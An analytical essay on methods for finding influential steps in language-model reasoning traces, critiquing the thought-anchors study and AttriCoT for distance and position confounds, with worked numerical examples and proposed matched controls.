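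The supplementary experiments include interventions on high-scoring regions. Such interventions can compare the effects of deleting high-scoring, random and low-scoring windows of equal length. To separate the score from position, the windows must also come from the same part of the trace. Otherwise, deleting high-scoring windows could do more harm simply because more of them contain the final calculation. Predictability would also need a control, since a window that repeats an earlier result may score highly even though the model could do without it.

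## Do the important steps of a reasoning trace stay important once distance is taken into account?

A sentence in a reasoning trace can influence everything after it. An early sentence is followed by many others, most of them far away, while a late one is followed by only a few, all of them close. Any score that averages a sentence's influence over the later text therefore depends on the sentence's position as well as its content. This affects the evidence for the claim that a few steps steer a whole trace.

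### Three ways to find important sentences

Bogdan and colleagues call such steps thought anchors. In the early version of their paper, they studied 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning generated by its larger model R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the sentences by function. About 33 percent were calculations, 15.5 percent were planning, and 14 percent expressed uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking sentences such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier".

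Their main measure, counterfactual importance, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of final answers when the model is resampled with and without a sentence. For example, if a problem has two likely answers and the model reaches the first in 50 percent of continuations without the sentence and 90 percent with it, the divergence is 0.51.

By this measure, planning and uncertainty sentences mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. The pattern was similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the right answer, 19. No other sentence in that trace had higher counterfactual importance.

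An older measure interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by that measure, and sentence 13 didn't stand out. Forced answering puts every sentence right next to the answer, so distance can't bias the comparison between sentences. But it also cuts off the later text through which a plan takes effect, which is much of what a study of planning needs to measure.

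The second method uses attention. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention each sentence received from later sentences, leaving out nearby ones. They then looked for heads whose averages had high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far above the rest, and called these receiver heads. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and very little to calculations.

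These 16 heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. The average for randomly selected heads was 0.45. A sentence's position could account for some of the correlation in both groups, because it affects every head's averages. Only the difference of 0.15 is therefore evidence that receiver heads share something distinctive.

The third method, attention suppression, measures the direct effect of each sentence on each later one.

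### Agreement through distance alone

Bogdan and colleagues compared the methods by rank correlation, computed separately for each trace and then averaged.

| Comparison | Average correlation | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling, per sentence | 0.22 | 18 of 20 |
| Attention suppression and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 19 of 20 |
| Attention suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | not given |

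They take this agreement as support for the methods. But two measures can agree simply because both fall with distance. Suppose 10 percent of the sentence pairs in a trace are near and 90 percent are far. Both measures average 1 for near pairs and 0 for far ones, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around each average, and within each group they are completely unrelated. Distance then contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1² = 0.09 to each measure, and the unrelated variation contributes 0.6² = 0.36. The correlation over all pairs is

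0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.20.

The rank correlation would be somewhat lower, about 0.16. The two measures would appear to agree, even though among near pairs a higher score on one wouldn't predict a higher score on the other. Finding a positive correlation in 19 of 20 traces doesn't rule this out, because shared decay with distance would produce one in almost every trace.

Shared decay with distance could also explain why the correlation is higher for nearby pairs, since influence changes fastest over the first few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that nearby pairs reflect direct effects better, which is plausible because resampling also includes indirect effects. But shared decay alone can produce a large rise. Suppose both measures fall as 1/d, where d is the distance in sentences, with equal unrelated variation at every distance. If all the pairs in a 144-sentence trace give a correlation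 of 0.20, the pairs fewer than five sentences apart will give 0.54.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could correlate the two measures among pairs exactly one sentence apart, then exactly two apart, and so on, and average the correlations. If the agreement came only from shared decay with distance, this average would be close to zero.

Position can also affect the per-sentence correlation of 0.22, because both scores are averages over later sentences and a sentence's position can raise or lower both. This correlation should be measured by comparing sentences at similar positions.

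The attention-suppression scores for the binary-digits trace come closer to a matched comparison. Bogdan and colleagues identified links between sentences 12 and 43, 43 and 65, 12 and 66, 32 and 46, and 32 and 59. In the first link, the model decides to check its answer of 20, and 31 sentences later it states the conflicting answer of 19. Each link is a local maximum, meaning it scores higher than neighbouring pairs of sentences. Those pairs are almost the same distance apart, so a smooth decline with distance can't explain the peaks.

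Chance can produce peaks too. In a grid of random numbers, about one cell in nine is higher than all eight of its neighbours. The 74 sentences that Bogdan and colleagues print from this trace form 2,701 pairs, so random scores would produce about 300 peaks. The five links make sense as steps in an argument, but a stronger test would have someone mark the expected links before seeing the scores.

### What leaving out nearby pairs achieves

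The receiver-head analysis controls for distance only by leaving out each sentence's nearest neighbours. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this doesn't fully remove the effect of position, and they describe two remaining distortions.

The first is proximity. Sentences attend more to recent text, and a late sentence has only nearby sentences after it. In the example of a 120-sentence trace, sentence 100 is at most 19 sentences away from any later one, while sentence 20 can be up to 99 away. To see how much this matters, suppose attention depends only on the distance d, falling as 1/d.

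| Later sentences included in the average | Score of sentence 20 | Score of sentence 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.052 | 0.187 | 3.6 |
| All but the nearest four | 0.033 | 0.098 | 3.0 |
| All but the nearest ten | 0.025 | 0.069 | 2.7 |

Attention in this example depends only on distance, so both sentences should count as equally important. Excluding four neighbours removes a small part of the false difference, and excluding ten removes a little more but leaves the last ten sentences without a score.

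The second distortion, attention dilution, works in the opposite direction. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so sentences late in a trace spread their attention over more earlier text. Suppose every tenth sentence is important and later text divides its attention equally among the important sentences so far. The first important sentence receives all the attention for ten sentences, half for the next ten, then a third, and so on, which averages 0.29 over ten such stretches. The tenth shares the attention with nine others from the start, so it receives 0.10. An early sentence can therefore score nearly three times as high as a late one that matters just as much.

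Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two distortions should cancel out. They considered weighting the attention scores by position but decided against it because exploratory checks found no evidence that either distortion invalidated a result. They give no figures for these checks, so readers can't tell how large an effect the checks could have detected.

Controlling for distance is most likely to weaken the result for self-checking sentences, which receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have low counterfactual importance. These sentences tend to come in the second half of a trace, where proximity raises the attention score, so position could explain part of the disagreement between the two measures. Alternatively, later text may actually refer back to the checks, even though most of them confirm the answer rather than change it.

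Proximity and dilution change gradually along a trace, so neither can explain a sharp peak in attention at one sentence in the middle. In the binary-digits trace, attention from receiver heads peaked at sentences that start a calculation or state a key conclusion. These peaks are better evidence of importance than a category's average over the whole trace, because each peak can be compared with surrounding sentences at nearly the same position.

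Bogdan and colleagues also compared the reasoning model with the base version of Qwen-14B, which lacks the training on R1's reasoning. They ran the base model on the same traces and identified its own 16 receiver heads. The highest-scoring sentences in the reasoning model received 1.8 times as much attention as the highest-scoring sentences in the base model. Because both models processed the same text, sentence placement can't explain the difference, although the reasoning model could still respond more strongly to position. The result is tentative because the Llama-based model showed no such difference.

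### Random heads from the same layers

In another experiment, Bogdan and colleagues used a matched random control for heads instead of sentences. Receiver heads are more common in late layers, so disabling them might do more harm than disabling random heads only because late layers matter more. To rule this out, they disabled as many other heads in each layer as there were receiver heads disabled in that layer. With no heads disabled, the model answered 64.1 percent correctly over 16 runs on each of 32 problems.

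| Heads disabled, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without matched heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 512 heads disabled, the difference of 9.6 points was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Disabling 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were among the 512 receiver heads, so there weren't enough others to serve as controls. For these layers, the control used the heads with the lowest kurtosis, some of which were also receiver heads. If 60 percent of a layer's heads are receiver heads, for example, the two groups share 20 percent of the layer. This overlap probably reduces the measured difference.

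The matching rules out the number of heads per layer as an explanation, so the result is good evidence that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others. But disabling a head removes its attention to every sentence, so the experiment can't show that the sentences these heads attend to most are the important ones. It also doesn't address the distance between sentences.

### Decay between reasoning steps

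Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how steps influence later steps in much larger collections of traces. Their method, AttriCoT, splits a trace into steps at blank lines, merging them if there are more than 100. It deletes one step or one piece of the question at a time and recomputes the probability of every later step as originally written. One run of the model gives a step's effect on all later steps, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

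AttriCoT then fits a linear model for each step t:

average log probability per token of step t = γ + sum of the scores β of all earlier pieces still present,

where γ is a constant. In the main experiments, Wei and colleagues made one deletion per piece and didn't penalise large scores, so the linear model fits the measurements exactly. Each score is then simply the leave-one-out influence, divided by the number of tokens in the target. The regression does more work in an extended version that also deletes pairs of steps, which improved the results only slightly.

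To measure decay, they average the absolute scores of all pairs of reasoning steps at distance d:

L(d) = (|β(1, 1+d)| + |β(2, 2+d)| + … + |β(T−d, T)|) / (T − d),

where β(i, j) is the score of step i for step j and T is the number of reasoning steps. This is a proximity profile with absolute values in place of signed influence. It fell rapidly over the first few steps and then flattened into a long tail. The rate of decline was similar in all four models they tested, although it was noticeably slower for Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Barenholtz had measured a similar shape in prose and speech, and Wei and colleagues extend the evidence to reasoning traces.

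The long tail of L(d) could contain many small disturbances that have nothing to do with the reasoning. If half of all distant deletions raise a step's log probability by 0.02 and half lower it by 0.02, the average influence is zero but L(d) is 0.02. The greatest distances also come from very few pairs. In a 100-step trace, only ten pairs are 90 steps apart, and each joins one of the first ten steps to one of the last ten, so a high value at that distance could come from the special role of opening steps.

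### The missing recency ranking

To evaluate the scores, Wei and colleagues took each step as the target, removed up to 20 percent of the earlier pieces, choosing those a method ranked highest, and measured the fall in the target's log probability. They summarise the result as the area under the curve, where higher is better. The table shows their results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The divergence measure, their adaptation of attention suppression, deletes a step and measures the change in all of the model's next-token probabilities. DS-Qwen-14B is the model from the thought anchors study.

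| Model | Divergence measure | AttriCoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 195.6 | 231.0 | 18% |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 181.8 | 216.7 | 19% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 123.4 | 138.6 | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 161.3 | 166.6 | 3% |

Wei and colleagues report the gain as up to 15–30 percent. The figures in the table are lower because they use the stronger of two variants of the divergence measure. AttriCoT also won on four other datasets, except with Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, where the divergence measure was slightly ahead.

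The test suits AttriCoT particularly well because a method scores well by finding deletions that lower the log probability of the original text, which is what AttriCoT's scores measure. The divergence measure also includes changes that make the original text more likely, and changes in the probabilities of words that the model didn't write. The gains therefore show that AttriCoT is better specifically at predicting drops in the log probability of the original text.

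Like the main tests of AT2, the comparison doesn't include a recency-only ranking, which would remove the latest steps first. Suppose a target has ten earlier steps whose influences add up. Their invented values at distances 1 to 10 are 1.00, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02, 0.60, 0 and 0. Only the step at distance 8 has unusual influence for its distance. The table shows what happens when each method removes two steps.

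| Ranking | Steps removed | Total fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | Distances 1 and 8 | 1.60 |
| Recency | Distances 1 and 2 | 1.50 |
| Random | Any two | 0.52 on average |

Ranking steps by recency achieves 94 percent of the best possible result but misses the one step a reader would want to know about. Given the steep decline in L(d), a recency ranking might do well on real traces too. Without its score on those traces, readers can't tell how much of AttriCoT's score of 231 on DS-Llama-8B comes from choosing nearby steps and how much from identifying the steps that matter.

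The lack of a position-only baseline also affects the comparison with language models that ranked the steps by reading them, the best of which scored 136 on the same traces. When asked for the most important steps, a language model might pick an early premise instead of the sentence just before the target. Its low score could then reflect too little preference for nearby text rather than a poor analysis of the reasoning. A fair baseline should treat the question separately, because the question's sentences can stay influential even though they are the furthest from most targets.

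### An artefact of averaging

Wei and colleagues also asked which steps of a trace most influence what follows. They first averaged each step's absolute scores over all later steps, including those of the final answer. They identified an artefact in many of the resulting curves, a steep rise towards the end of the reasoning that made the last steps look by far the most influential.

The cause is easiest to see when every step is equally influential. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, and each step has an influence of 1 on the next step, 0.5 on the one after that, 0.25 on the third, and so on. The total influence of step 50 is

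1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.00.

Dividing the total by the 50 later steps gives an average of 0.04. Step 95 has nearly the same total, 1.94, but only five later steps, so its average is 0.39. Almost all of the total comes from the first few later steps, so additional distant steps lower the average without adding much to the total.

The remedy is an exponentially weighted average of the scores for later steps, where a step at distance d has weight r^(d−1) and r is below 1. Wei and colleagues set r so that 90 percent of the weight falls within the average number of steps in the final answer. If that average is ten, r is 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79.

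| Step | Later steps | Total influence | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 95 | 5 | 1.94 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

If the last ten steps are the final answer, the curve for the reasoning ends at step 90, where the weighted average is only 11 percent too high, while the plain average is five times its value at step 50. The correction is weaker for traces with unusually short answers. If a trace had two answer steps but r was still 0.79, the weighted average at the last reasoning step would be 0.78, more than twice its value in the middle.

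On the real traces, weighting removed the steep rise and left the middle of the curves roughly flat. For DS-Llama-8B and DS-Qwen-14B, influence fell at the end of the reasoning on mathematics problems and rose on the other datasets. For DS-Qwen3-8B, it fell over the first part of the reasoning and again at the end. The steep rise therefore came mostly from how influence was calculated, but smaller differences remained at the ends of the curves.

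The weighted average is less suitable for finding thought anchors because it mainly measures effects on the next few steps. With r at 0.79, an effect on a step 40 places later gets about 1/8,000 of the weight of an equal effect on the next step. If a plan sets up a calculation that the model carries out much later, the plan's effect on that calculation will add almost nothing to the weighted average.

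Dividing each score by L(d), the average at its distance, would avoid both problems. In the 100-step example, every score equals the average at its distance, so every step has a lift of 1. A plan with an unusually strong effect 40 steps later would also stand out.

The same kind of averaging may affect another result. Wei and colleagues divided the average score of the question's parts by the average score of everything before the target. This ratio started high, fell, then rose to a peak between the middle and the last fifth of the output. They interpret the rise as the model returning to the question to verify its answer, and say they plan to check this.

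Suppose, however, that a question has five parts, each with a constant influence of 0.1 on every step, while the influence of earlier steps halves with distance as before. The total influence on each step is still about 2.5. At step 20, it is spread over 24 earlier pieces, so the ratio for each part of the question is 0.1 / (2.5/24) = 0.96. At step 80, it is spread over 84 pieces, and the ratio is 3.4. The question seems to become much more important, although its influence never changes.

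This can't explain why the measured ratio falls again after its peak, so the model may still return to the question at that stage. The question's share of the total influence is a better guide, because in this example it stays at 20 percent. In the real traces, the share started high and gradually declined, and the later rise was less clear.

Averages over whole traces have the same weakness. The average absolute score for DS-Llama-8B was 0.21 on GSM8K and 0.03 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with much longer traces. Under the halving rule, a 20-step trace averages 0.19 and a 100-step trace averages 0.04, although each step influences its neighbours just as strongly in both. The lower score on GPQA therefore doesn't show that steps in GPQA traces depend less on one another.

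### A matched comparison for planning sentences

Planning and backtracking sentences are unlikely to have high counterfactual importance just because they are near the answer. Nearness would favour late sentences, but in the analysis by Bogdan and colleagues, sentences stating the final answer, which come last, had the lowest importance. Sentences setting up the problem, which come first, had moderate to high importance.

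Early position is a more plausible confound. Replacing almost any sentence may change the answer while the model could still reach several, but few replacements can once nearly all continuations agree. Bogdan and colleagues left out sentences after the point where more than 98 percent of continuations gave the same answer, but replacements can become less likely to change the answer long before that. They also plotted each category's average importance against its average position, which shows whether the categories differ in position but doesn't compare sentences at the same position.

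In the binary-digits trace, where positions run from 0 to 73, planning sentences have an average position of 34 and calculations 37. Position therefore probably explains little of the difference between the two categories in that trace, but the other 19 traces could be different.

A direct test would compare each planning sentence with nearby calculations in the same trace, which are about the same distance from the start and from the final answer. This is practical because seven of the eight planning sentences in the binary-digits trace have a calculation within five sentences. Matching on length would keep longer sentences from gaining an advantage, and the same procedure would work for backtracking sentences. The early version of the paper doesn't report this comparison, although it needs only the importance scores that Bogdan and colleagues already had. According to Wei and colleagues,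 the version presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 also allows deleting a sentence instead of suppressing attention to it.

AttriCoT's scores would allow a second test, because they measure effects on later steps as well as on the answer. A researcher could label the steps by function, subtract from each score the average at the same distance, and compare planning steps with calculations. Wei and colleagues list the role of different types of steps as future work. Their collections have hundreds of problems each, while the 20 traces in the thought anchors study come from ten problems. The two traces for a problem share its difficulty and its likely mistakes, so a researcher computing a confidence interval for the smaller study should resample problems rather than sentences or traces.
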